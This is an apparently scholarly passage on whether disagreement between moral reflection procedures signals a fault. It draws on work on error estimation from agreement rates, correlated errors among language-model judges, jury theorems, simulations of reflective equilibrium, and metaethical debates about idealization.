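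*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derived the calculation of error rates from agreement rates and tested it on classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "fruit". Each classifier used different clues, such as spelling or the verbs that appear near the phrase. When the researchers assumed that three classifiers failed independently, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range.

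Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, accepts their general formula for agreement but argues that their solution for independent failures multiplies terms that can't be multiplied that way. One problem with multiplying overall error rates is that both procedures may err more often on questions whose right answer is yes than on those whose right answer is no. They will then fail together more often than the multiplication predicts, as they do with a mix of easy and hard questions. Corrada-Emmanuel's method avoids this by estimating a separate error rate for each right answer.

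### When procedures fail together

The three-procedure calculation can completely miss errors that all three procedures share. Suppose A, B and C are all wrong on the same 20% of questions and right on the rest. Every agreement rate is then 100%, so every margin is 1 and the formula returns an error rate of zero for all three. Asking more questions of the same kind would only make this false result look more certain.

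Without independence, agreement rates alone can't determine error rates. Three procedures have seven unknown error rates (one for each procedure, one for each pair and one for all three together) but only four agreement rates (one for each pair and one for all three). Infinitely many solutions fit, so Platanios and colleagues chose the one in which failures are as close to independent as possible. With all four of their classifiers, this reduced the average mistake in the estimates from 2.8 percentage points to 0.5. But the choice was a guess about those classifiers, and the researchers could confirm that it worked by using roughly 20,000 labelled examples in each category. In the example of A, B and C, the same rule would choose the solution with no errors, because the rates of joint error would then be zero, as independence predicts.

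*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a more general result about panels of language models that label items yes or no. With no limit on how the models' errors depend on each other, no pattern of answers gives any information about what share of the items are truly yes. This is because the panel could have produced the same pattern for the yes items as for the no items, in which case its answers carry no information.

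Outside evidence about accuracy changes this. Suppose the panel's majority says yes to 60% of the items, and separate tests show that it is right on at least 90% of true yes items and 90% of true no items. The share of true yes items must then be between 56% and 67%. To test reflection procedures this way, we would need moral questions whose answers we already know, and the procedures' accuracy on those questions would have to be evidence of their accuracy on questions like the one about the trillion barely happy lives.

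When only some of the procedures share errors, the formula can underestimate their error rates and overestimate those of the others. Suppose A, B and C are each wrong on 10% of the questions. A and B are both wrong on 8%, while C's errors are independent of theirs. A and B then agree on 96% of the questions, and C agrees with each on 82%. The formula gives error rates of 2% for A and B and 17% for C, so C looks the worst even though all three are wrong equally often.

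A fourth procedure, D, might reveal the problem. If D is also wrong on 10% of the questions and its errors are independent of the others', the calculation with A, C and D gives A an error rate of 10%. The calculation with A, B and C gave 2%, so the two estimates can't both be right. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes this kind of check, based on the conjecture that groups of three give consistent results when error correlations are small and conflicting results when they are large. But the check can't detect every shared fault. If every pair among the four were wrong together on 8% of the questions, every group of three would give the same false estimate of 2%.

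Even when it is clear that something is wrong, it is hard to find out which procedures share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated about half a million data sets with four medical tests, of which the first two tended to miss the same patients. Three standard statistical checks identified the right pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly pointed to the third and fourth tests 50% to 65% of the time. Statisticians can add the suspected dependence to their model, but *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) explains that the extra unknowns can leave too little information for a unique answer.

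### From an error to a fault

A procedure is sound if its design and execution have no defects. A sound procedure can still get a hard question wrong, just as a competent doctor can misdiagnose a rare disease. If procedures disagree on a question that has one right answer, at least one of their answers is wrong, but the disagreement is only evidence that a procedure is faulty.

Bayes' theorem shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 cross-checks like the one between A and C, at least one procedure has a fault. If faulty pairs diverge 80% of the time and sound pairs diverge 10% of the time, 240 of the 300 faulty pairs and 70 of the 700 sound pairs will diverge. Of the 310 pairs that diverge, 240 have a fault, so divergence raises the probability of a fault from 30% to about 77%. But if sound pairs diverge 70% of the time, 490 of them will diverge, and divergence raises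 the probability only to about 33%.

With the original figures, 60 faulty pairs and 630 sound pairs agree, so agreement lowers the probability of a fault to about 9%. If shared faults make faulty pairs diverge 20% of the time instead of 80%, 240 faulty pairs agree, and agreement lowers the probability of a fault only to about 28%.

| Chance of divergence with a fault | Chance of divergence without a fault | Probability of a fault after divergence | Probability of a fault after agreement |
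|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |
| 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |

How strongly divergence suggests error depends on the ratio between the first two columns. In the first row a faulty pair is eight times as likely to diverge as a sound pair, and in the second it is barely more likely. Someone who doesn't know how often sound procedures diverge therefore can't say how worried to be about C's "no". Simulations of reflective equilibrium can help to estimate that rate.

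Because procedures may share a fault, there is also a limit to how much confidence unanimous agreement can give, even among many procedures. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) shows with examples from archaeology, law and cryptography that additional unanimous evidence can make a conclusion less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the simulation of the person makes every procedure return yes regardless of the right answer. Otherwise, each procedure is independently right 90% of the time. If yes and no start out equally likely, three unanimous yeses raise the probability that yes is right to 98.5%, but with twenty it is only 93%, and with fifty about 60%. Fifty independent procedures that were each wrong 10% of the time would almost never all agree, so their agreement suggests that the simulation is flawed.

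### More than two possible answers

If a question has more than two possible answers, two procedures can both be wrong and still disagree. The disagreement rate becomes

d = e₁ + e₂ − e₁₂ − s

where s is the share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer. The minimum error rate survives, because the two error rates must still add up to at least d. So does the lack of a maximum, since both procedures can still give the same wrong answers to everything.

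The simple three-procedure formula doesn't work when questions have more than two possible answers. Suppose two procedures are each wrong on 10% of the questions and both are wrong on 8%. They disagree on 4% of the questions if their wrong answers always match when both are wrong, and on 12% if they never match. We therefore can't tell from agreement rates alone how often the procedures fail together and how often their wrong answers match. Dawid and Skene's method can handle more than two answers, but it has to estimate how often each observer gives each wrong answer, and it still assumes independence.

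If mistakes were scattered among the possible answers, agreement would be more reassuring on a question with many answers than on a yes-or-no question, because two procedures would rarely make the same mistake. Evidence from language models suggests that mistakes often cluster instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%, often because one wrong option was particularly attractive. If a moral question has one attractive wrong answer, such as a simple principle that overlooks something, agreement on it would be little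 more reassuring than on a yes-or-no question.

Counting how often each procedure gives each answer can reveal errors, even without comparing the answers question by question. Corrada-Emmanuel considered two graders, a group of researchers who voted and the language model GPT-4. Each grader compared 25 pairs of chatbot responses and marked the first response better, the second better or the two as tied. The researchers called 10 pairs ties and GPT-4 called 3. From the totals alone, Corrada-Emmanuel calculated that, whatever the right answers were, at least one grader must have been right on no more than about 46% of the pairs in one of the three categories. Judged by human experts' decisions, the lowest accuracy was about 14%, for GPT-4 on ties, so the calculation revealed a problem but greatly understated it.

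### When the majority identifies the faulty procedure

A and B return yes on the trillion barely happy lives, and C returns no. If we somehow knew that at most one procedure was wrong on this question, it would have to be C. Otherwise, the two-to-one split is only evidence that C is wrong, and its strength depends on how accurate the procedures are and how often they are wrong together.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that procedures A, B and C are each independently wrong on 10% of questions, whichever answer is right. The chance that A and B are right and C is wrong is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The chance that A and B are wrong and C is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. So when A and B agree and C disagrees, the majority is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, which means it has a 90% chance of being right. This is the same as the probability that A alone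 is right, because B's and C's opposing votes cancel out.

If A and B are wrong together on 8% of questions instead of 1%, the probability that they are right after this split falls to 55%. If C is also somewhat more accurate than they are, with an error rate of 5%, that probability falls to 37%, and C is probably right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar increase in joint errors among three language models from different companies. The models were each 91% to 93% accurate at judging which of two responses was better, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

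The usual argument for trusting majorities comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*, such theorems assume that one alternative is objectively correct. This report also makes that assumption, but independence is much harder to secure.

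*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much independence matters. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Giving more accurate models more weight, or using Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

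A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the votes alone which one. If two of A, B and C make the same tempting mistake and the third avoids it, a majority vote will wrongly identify the third as faulty.

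Another problem with taking a majority over many runs of one procedure is that it makes consistent errors more frequent, even though it makes random ones less frequent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small model that accepted about 88% of correct answers and 79% of incorrect ones. Although the model could distinguish the two to some extent, a majority over many independent runs would accept nearly everything. Majority voting works here only if the procedure is right more than half the time both on questions whose answer is yes and on those whose answer is no. B's hundred copies could fail this test if they lean towards yes on every question about creating people.

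Shared evidence can mislead a majority of any size. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors who see the same evidence don't meet the jury theorem's independence condition, even if each reasons alone. Adding jurors can reduce mistakes in reading the evidence but can't correct misleading evidence. If grief distorted the interviews that A, B and C share, adding procedures that use those interviews would not correct the distortion. C's "no" might then be right only because its delegates happened to give the distorted answers less weight.

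## How often sound procedures disagree in simulations of reflective equilibrium

Divergence is strong evidence of a fault only if sound procedures seldom diverge. Nobody can run A, B and C thousands of times to measure how often they diverge, but philosophers have run small computer models of reflective equilibrium that many times. In these models, the researcher controls the starting judgments and the rules, and can check whether each run ended where it should have.

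### How the model works

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built the model that several later studies use. It represents a topic as a short list of sentences and their negations. Arguments link the sentences, so accepting some commits a person to others. The simulated person has commitments, which are the sentences they currently accept, and a theory, which is a set of sentences that serve as principles. The commitments may conflict in ways the person hasn't noticed, but the theory must be consistent.

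A score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

score = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Each of the three measures equals 1 − x², where x is a penalty:

- Account is the fit between theory and commitments. The penalty is one point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 points for each implication of the theory that the person hasn't accepted, divided by the number of sentences (without their negations).
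- Systematicity rewards theories that imply a lot with few principles. The penalty is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves.
- Faithfulness is closeness to the starting commitments. The penalty is one point for each starting commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of sentences. New commitments cost nothing.

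The program holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest score. It then holds the theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest score. It repeats these steps until neither step changes anything. If several new options tie for the best score, it picks one at random. The process always stops, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations.

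The best kind of end point is a full equilibrium, in which the combination of theory and commitments has the highest possible score and the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. By this standard, a run is sound if it follows the rules and ends in a full equilibrium. When Beisbart and colleagues tried 500 random sets of starting commitments on one topic, 95% of the runs reached the highest possible score, and 75% of those ended in a full equilibrium. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. A run can miss the best combination because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time.

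Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, studied the model both mathematically and by simulation. One of Freivogel's examples uses four sentences from the debate about when it is permissible to kill one person to save five:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
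3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five workmen.
4. One must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and contradicts sentence 2. The person starts out accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

Suppose the theory is sentence 4 alone. It contradicts one commitment and implies one sentence the person hasn't accepted, sentence 4 itself, so the account penalty is 1.3 ÷ 4, or 0.325. Account is therefore 0.894, the other two measures are 1, and the score is 0.942. A theory that lists the three starting judgments fits them better but needs three principles and scores 0.909, so the program picks sentence 4.

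Next it adjusts the commitments. If the person accepts sentence 4 but still thinks the bystander may divert the trolley, the score is 0.966. If they reverse that judgment, faithfulness falls to 0.938, but the fit becomes perfect and the score rises to 0.994. The person therefore concludes that the bystander may not divert the trolley. No further change raises the score, and the result is a full equilibrium.

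### Same person, same rules, different luck

Two runs of this model with the same starting commitments and the same weights can still end differently, because the model chooses at random between tied options. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. The person starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7, so either sentence 1 or sentence 2, taken as a principle, would account for three of the five commitments and contradict one.

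In the run they describe, the program first picks a theory of sentences 2 and 3, though a theory of sentences 1 and 7 would have scored equally well. The program later drops sentence 3 because the gain in simplicity outweighs the loss of fit, and the person ends up with sentence 2 as their only principle. If the program had first picked the other theory, the person would have ended up with sentence 1 instead. The two end points agree only on sentence 5 and contradict each other on four sentences. On each of the other two, the person has a view at only one of the end points.

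Both end points are full equilibria, so neither run is faulty by the model's standard. Since the example is symmetrical, each end point should come up about half the time, which makes the noise floor about 50%. The tie disappears if the person starts out rejecting sentence 6 instead of accepting it, and every run then settles on the first principle.

Freivogel measured how common such cases are. The program generated 13,000 topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight random arguments, and two random sets of starting commitments per topic, for a total of 26,000 setups. In 13,621 of them, at least one sequence of choices led to a full equilibrium. Freivogel followed every branch that a random choice could open and found that 10,440 of these setups (77%) had only one reachable full equilibrium, while the other 23% had more than one.

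That 23% is not a noise floor, because one end point may be much more likely than the others. If each of these setups had exactly two equally likely end points, two runs would disagree half the time, and the noise floor across all the setups would average about 12%.

### Different starting commitments

Starting commitments make a much larger difference. In 2,444 of Freivogel's 13,000 topics, each of the two sets of starting commitments led to exactly one full equilibrium. Since the rules were also the same, neither luck nor the rules can explain any difference between the two results. The two equilibria were the same in 648 of these topics (27%) and differed in the rest.

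If we treated every such difference as a sign of a fault, we would wrongly suspect one in 73% of these sound pairs. That is close to the 70% at which, in the earlier example, divergence hardly raised the probability of a fault. But the 73% counts two results as different if they differ on any of the seven sentences. The average rate for a single sentence could be anywhere from about 10%, if the results that differ do so on only one sentence, to 73%, if they do so on all seven. These figures also count two people as differing when one has a view and the other has none.

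Freivogel also asked whether people's views become more compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction. This comparison included setups with several equilibria, which gave 7,368 pairs of results. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. A person whose own starting commitments are inconsistent is incompatible with everyone. A full equilibrium removes such inconsistencies, so part of the increase has little to do with people coming closer together.

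A second measure avoids this problem. It gives two points of difference for each sentence on which the results contradict each other and one point for each sentence on which only one person has a view. By this measure, median similarity rose slightly, and pairs that started more alike generally ended more alike. Most pairs still ended up with views that no one could consistently combine.

Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. This happened when the only theories that could account for both people's commitments were unattractively complicated. Each person then chose a simpler theory that contradicted the other's, and revised their commitments to fit it.

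Freivogel tested the objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything by running the model on 30 topics from every possible set of starting commitments. With seven sentences, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 such sets. In the median topic, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. The process therefore rules out most positions. But in all 30 topics, every sentence belonged to some full equilibrium, and so did its negation. If we knew only that a procedure was sound, we could not rule out either answer to a yes-or-no question.

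A single starting point allows much less freedom. The equilibria reachable from one start together included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 cases. Freivogel concludes that more than one result can be justified, though what a person is justified in believing depends on where they started.

The chance of disagreement also depends on the question. *Reflective equilibrium: conception, formalization, application* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) describes Richard Lohse's simulations of citizens who hold rival moral doctrines and might come to share one conception of justice. Lohse found that more citizens accept the conception when more of the doctrines imply it. When all four doctrines in a simulated society implied it, about 75% of runs ended in acceptance. Two citizens of the same society would then disagree about whether to accept it at most 38% of the time on average, since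 2 × 0.745 × 0.255 = 0.38. The question about the trillion barely happy lives is harder, because the main ethical theories give opposite answers to it.

Removing contested judgments from the starting commitments could reduce disagreement. Brun and colleagues report Folke Tersman's argument that people should stop treating a judgment as a considered judgment if they find that equally competent people reject it. Their results would then be less likely to differ radically. But Tersman accepts that they would also have fewer judgments to work from, which would leave more choices open and make a unique result less likely. Their results might then differ by chance instead of because of different inputs.

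### Ten people with one rule each

In Freivogel's simulations, everyone can consider every sentence at once. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) instead models people who meet cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone thinks up a new thought experiment. Each case has five features that are either present or absent, so there are 32 possible cases. A person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of features by which another case can differ and still fall under the rule.

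Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. If the intuition agrees with the rule, or there isn't one, the person follows the rule. If they conflict, the person can do one of four things:

- change the central case
- change the tolerance
- ignore the intuition
- postpone the case

Most simulated people favour one of these strategies, using it at least 90% of the time, but some choose at random. None of them reconsiders a case after classifying it, and any later change to the rule has to respect that classification.

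A small example with four features shows how two people who start with the same rule can end up with different ones. Suppose both have YYYN as their central case, where Y means that a feature is present and N that it is absent, and both accept any case that differs from it in at most one feature. Their rule rejects NYYY, which differs in two features, but their intuition is to accept it. One person changes the central case to YYYY and the other changes it to NYYN. Both rules now accept NYYY, and neither person has made a mistake. But when they meet YYNY and have no intuition about it, the first person accepts it and the second rejects it. Both will keep those classifications, which limit how each can change their rule later.

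Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran this process with ten people at a time and counted how many different equilibria they reached. When the ten began with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. If ten people reach nine different equilibria, only one of the 45 possible pairs agrees. After averaging over the other settings, the highest agreement from different starting rules was still lower than the lowest agreement from a shared one.

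Starting from the same rule did not guarantee agreement, however. The ten diverged more when more cases came with intuitions, even when they all had the same intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to choose differently. People who usually changed their tolerance diverged less than those who usually changed their central case, since there are fewer ways to change a tolerance, but some lowered it so far that they rejected every case.

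The ten simulated people came close to agreement only when they shared the same starting rule, tendency to use particular strategies, ranking of which features matter most, proportion of cases with intuitions, and order of cases. Even then, those who chose strategies at random did worst. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried arranging the intuitions so that a case seemed acceptable only if it had a particular feature. This helped when no more than about 10% of cases had intuitions, but made no noticeable difference above that.

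This is the clearest simulated evidence that the order of reflection matters, but counting equilibria exaggerates how much people disagree about cases. Suppose two people each accept any case that differs from their central case in at most one of the five features, and their central cases differ in one feature. Each accepts 6 of the 32 cases, and they have 2 of these in common, so they disagree on 8 cases. The simulation counts these as different equilibria, even though the two people agree on 75% of cases.

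Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would find it even harder to agree, because their model's simplifications help each person reach an equilibrium. That doesn't follow for every simplification. The ban on reconsidering a case guarantees that each person finishes, but it also makes early differences permanent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that guaranteeing individual equilibrium may get in the way of a shared one. Real people who could return to old cases might undo some of these differences, or might never settle.

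People in these simulations also can't talk to each other. In a later model by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, described by Brun and colleagues, people consider how their neighbours classified each case. Groups with more connections were more likely to settle on the same principle. *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* examines a simpler task, in which people start with identical commitments and only have to find a rule that captures them. If they don't know what others have decided, they all find the same rule only under implausible assumptions that rule out chance.

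Communication might therefore reduce false alarms, but in a cross-check it would also make the procedures less separate.

### Different rules

The simulations provide the least evidence about divergence between procedures like A, B and C, which start from the same person's values but follow different rules. Beisbart and colleagues' model can at least show that such divergence happens without a fault, because two people might reasonably weight the same three measures differently.

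In the trolley example, suppose the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.05 for systematicity and 0.40 for faithfulness. The theory that lists the three starting judgments now has the highest score, 0.988, compared with 0.975 for the combination built on sentence 4. The person therefore keeps the judgment that the bystander may divert the trolley, which they gave up under Freivogel's weights. Both results are full equilibria, but each would look like a failure to find the best combination if we scored it with the other's weights.

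These results fit their theories perfectly, but one is more systematic and the other more faithful. Freivogel proves that if all the weights are positive, no combination can match the winner on all three measures and beat it on at least one. Freivogel also argues that every combination with this property wins under some choice of weights, but that claim is too strong. Suppose three combinations score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two measures. Neither of the first two matches or beats the third on both measures, but whatever the weights, one of them totals at least 0.5 and the third totals only 0.4. Changing the weights can therefore change the winner, but some combinations that involve a reasonable trade-off may never win.

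Two teams with slightly different weights would usually get the same result, unless their weights fell on opposite sides of a threshold where the result changes. Freivogel proves that a combination that scores highest under two sets of weights also scores highest under any mixture of them. In the trolley example, the combination built on sentence 4 scores higher than the list of three judgments until faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity.

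The weights are only one part of the rules. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four variants of the model. Each variant either squares the penalties, as the original model does, or leaves them as they are. Each also either considers every possible theory and set of commitments at each step or changes only one sentence at a time.

For each variant, Freivogel and Cacean measured how often runs reached the highest possible score, ended in a full equilibrium and produced consistent commitments. The results depended heavily on the topic, the weights and the number of sentences. For example, the variants that changed one sentence at a time reached the highest score less often as the number of sentences grew. No variant was best overall, and none did badly enough to be ruled out. These comparisons of performance don't show how often two variants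 would give the same person different answers.

It is easy to construct a case in which the two variants disagree. In the trolley example, they do so when account has a weight of 0.42, systematicity 0.19 and faithfulness 0.39, and both variants consider every option at each step. With squared penalties, the person adopts sentence 4 and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley. With unsquared penalties, the person keeps all three starting judgments. The procedures differ only in whether they square the penalties, and each run ends in a full equilibrium by its own scores. These weights were chosen to produce a close call, so the example shows that such disagreement is possible but not that it is common.

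### From the models to A, B and C

The 73% figure probably overstates how often results would differ in a cross-check that begins with one person. Freivogel compared randomly generated starting commitments, which often had little in common. Two interviews with the same person a week apart would probably produce much more similar commitments, and similar starting commitments tended to give similar results. But small differences could still change the result, as when one changed commitment broke the tie between two principles.

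The 23% of setups with more than one reachable equilibrium are more relevant to the noise floor of a single procedure. We can't infer from either figure how often C should differ from A, because a parliament and a reflective equilibrium work differently. Researchers could begin to estimate that by running Freivogel and Cacean's four variants from the same starting commitments and comparing the results sentence by sentence. They could then introduce a fault into one variant and see how much more often it diverged. Even this experiment would compare four versions of reflective equilibrium, which have much more in common than A, B and C do.

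Real topics are also far larger than the simulated ones. Freivogel points to a detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the precautionary principle that involves more than 100 elements. Seven sentences allow about 2,000 possible positions, while 100 would allow about 3¹⁰⁰, and Freivogel expects this to create more ties and more possible results. The simulations also use arguments that link sentences at random, whereas real moral arguments might push people more strongly towards the same conclusions, or might support several rival theories equally well.

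The model's definition of a sound run also omits whether the run's moral conclusions are true, which matters in the population example. A full equilibrium only needs the highest score under the chosen weights. If there is a right answer about the bystander and the trolley, one of the two equilibria in the trolley example is wrong, even though neither run broke a rule or missed a better score. Someone who believes in a right answer could reply that one set of weights was a design fault. The model has no standard for choosing the weights, so it offers no way to settle this.

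## Whether disagreement shows a mistake or the absence of a single answer

Anyone who treats C's "no" to the trillion barely happy lives as a sign of a fault relies on an argument like this:

1. The question has one right answer.
2. A sound procedure would reach that answer.
3. The procedures give different answers.
4. So at least one of them has a fault.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and repeated runs can establish premise 3. Premise 2 is too strong because sound procedures sometimes give wrong answers, so divergence is evidence of a fault but not proof. Even this weaker argument depends on what makes a moral answer right, which philosophers disagree about.

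### An answer that exists independently

If robust moral realism is true, the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so reflection procedures are like thermometers. If two thermometers in the same room show 18 and 25 degrees, at least one is wrong. Likewise, if A and C disagree about the trillion lives, at least one of them is wrong, so Premise 1 holds on this view.

Premise 2 is harder to defend. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that justification doesn't guarantee truth. Two people can be justified in believing things that contradict each other, for instance because they have different evidence. Beisbart and Brun also think that reflective equilibrium aims at understanding a subject through a theory, which involves goals besides truth. A moral theorist might choose a principle that people can apply over a more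 accurate one that they can't. A procedure with these goals could reach a false conclusion while working as intended.

Their example from physics shows how this can happen even where most people expect a right answer. Bohmian mechanics and the GRW theory are rival accounts of what happens when someone measures a quantum system. Each does better by some standards, so physicists have found it hard to choose between them. At most one describes the world correctly, but a physicist who favours the wrong one needn't have reasoned badly. The population question could likewise have a right answer that our methods can't reliably find.

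A blog post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, raises the more basic question of whether people would learn moral truths by reflecting, even if such truths exist and people can learn them. If people perceive moral truths through some kind of moral sense, a thousand years of argument might not bring B's copies any closer to those truths.

Under realism, it also matters whether a procedure reports what a person would believe or what they would want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely humanity is to achieve a very good future, argues that the true moral view could be so alien that people would not want to act on it. Some philosophers, called externalists, think that someone can believe an act is wrong without becoming any less inclined to do it. Suppose they are right, and that A reports what the person would believe about the trillion lives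 while B's copies vote for what they want. A and B could then give different answers even if A's answer was true and B counted the votes correctly.

### An answer that all rational people would share

The philosopher Michael Smith proposed in 1994 that people have a reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He also thinks that when we talk about reasons, we assume all fully rational people would want the same thing in the same circumstances.

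On this view, premises 1 and 2 are either both true or both false. If fully rational people would agree about the trillion lives, their shared answer is the right one, and any procedure that made a person fully rational would reach it. If they would not, there is no right answer of the kind Smith describes. A lasting disagreement between A and C could therefore mean that one of the procedures left the person irrational or badly informed, or that fully rational people would not agree as Smith expects.

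Smith's evidence for convergence is partly historical. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019), Smith observes that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, and infers that rational and informed people would probably settle their remaining disagreements. Smith thinks the best explanation of this convergence is that there are moral facts people can discover. Hassan replies that views can converge for reasons unrelated to such facts.

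Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their views moved towards those of other Americans, but political pressure started the change, so it is little evidence of what rational people would agree on. Values also may not be converging overall. A 2024 study by Jackson and Medvedev, which Forethought cites but has not checked, found that Western countries and the rest of the world had grown further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and euthanasia.

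### An answer that the procedure creates

For idealizing subjectivists, the right procedure's output determines what is valuable for a person. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason they have to idealize. If we want to know the time, we prefer a judge with good eyesight and a working clock because that judge is more likely to be right. This is the natural reason to idealize, but subjectivists can't give it, because they don't believe there is an independent fact about value to get right. If a person's attitudes determine what is valuable for them, it is unclear why idealized attitudes should do so rather than actual ones.

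David Sobel replied that subjectivists have their own reason to idealize. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, doesn't want to drink petrol. Better information lets people form desires about things as they really are. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reason is convincing in the petrol case, but it doesn't obviously justify other changes that idealizers tend to include, such as making the person calmer or more consistent.

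An election shows how creating an answer differs from tracking one. Suppose 100 people vote on three candidates:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | X | Z | Y |
| 35 | Y | Z | X |
| 25 | Z | Y | X |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, the winner is X. If Z, in last place, drops out and X and Y go to a run-off, Y wins by 60 votes to 40. If the winner is whoever would beat each rival one to one, Z wins, beating X by 60 to 40 and Y by 65 to 35. The three rules give different winners even though the votes were counted correctly. If the law requires a run-off, Y has won and anyone who announces X has made a mistake. But if no law or custom determines which rule to use, there is no fact about who won.

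Some subjectivists believe in one privileged procedure, whose answer is right by definition if it always gives the same one. When A and C disagree, they can't both match that procedure, so at least one of them is the wrong idealization or did not run properly. Their disagreement would then prove that there was a fault, which it can't prove on a realist view. But these subjectivists need a reason to privilege one procedure, and the usual suggestion is that the procedure should give the person full information.

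### Why full information may not settle the question

Several philosophers have argued that many procedures could give a person full information and still lead to different values. In 1988 David Velleman criticised Richard Brandt's proposal that a desire is rational if it would survive vivid exposure to all the relevant facts. Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in many ways, which can affect people's desires differently. One team might present the trillion lives as 1,000 billion units of welfare, while another shows a film of one person's barely happy day. Both presentations could be accurate, and the facts don't determine which one to use.

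Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare possible lives, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, and that nobody could know this about all of them at once. One of his examples is the life of an Amish person who doesn't know about other ways of living. Someone who remembers living in other ways can't experience that life as the Amish person does. A procedure could have someone live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the person would still have to compare the memories from some point of view, and once they know about other ways of living, they may remember the Amish life very differently from how it felt at the time.

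Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that appreciating a life can depend on a person's character. A restless explorer and a contented monk might each be unable to see the appeal of the other's life, and no one could have both characters at once. Anyone who judges between the two lives must have some character, and information about the lives doesn't determine which character that should be.

Carlsmith argues that the order of learning could also matter, as it did in some of the simulations. Two people might still differ even after both had eventually received all the information.

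Carlsmith also considers a machine that produces intense bliss. Suppose its regular users come to think that time in the machine is the greatest good. A procedure that includes the machine will probably produce this view, while a designer who leaves it out because it is addictive assumes that the users' new values are a distortion. Either choice involves a judgment about what matters, which the procedure was supposed to settle. Similarly, without an independent standard for values, a designer who wants to remove a person's biases has to decide which influences count as biases.

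These arguments suggest that "give the person full information" describes a large family of procedures, so subjectivists need some other reason for privileging one of them. Information can still be useful, since it would correct the mistake about the petrol.

### When no procedure is privileged

Without a privileged procedure, subjectivists lose their guarantee that premise 1 is true. Forethought argues that they should expect this. People usually become subjectivists because they doubt that there are objective standards of value, so it would be odd for them to believe in one objectively correct way to idealize.

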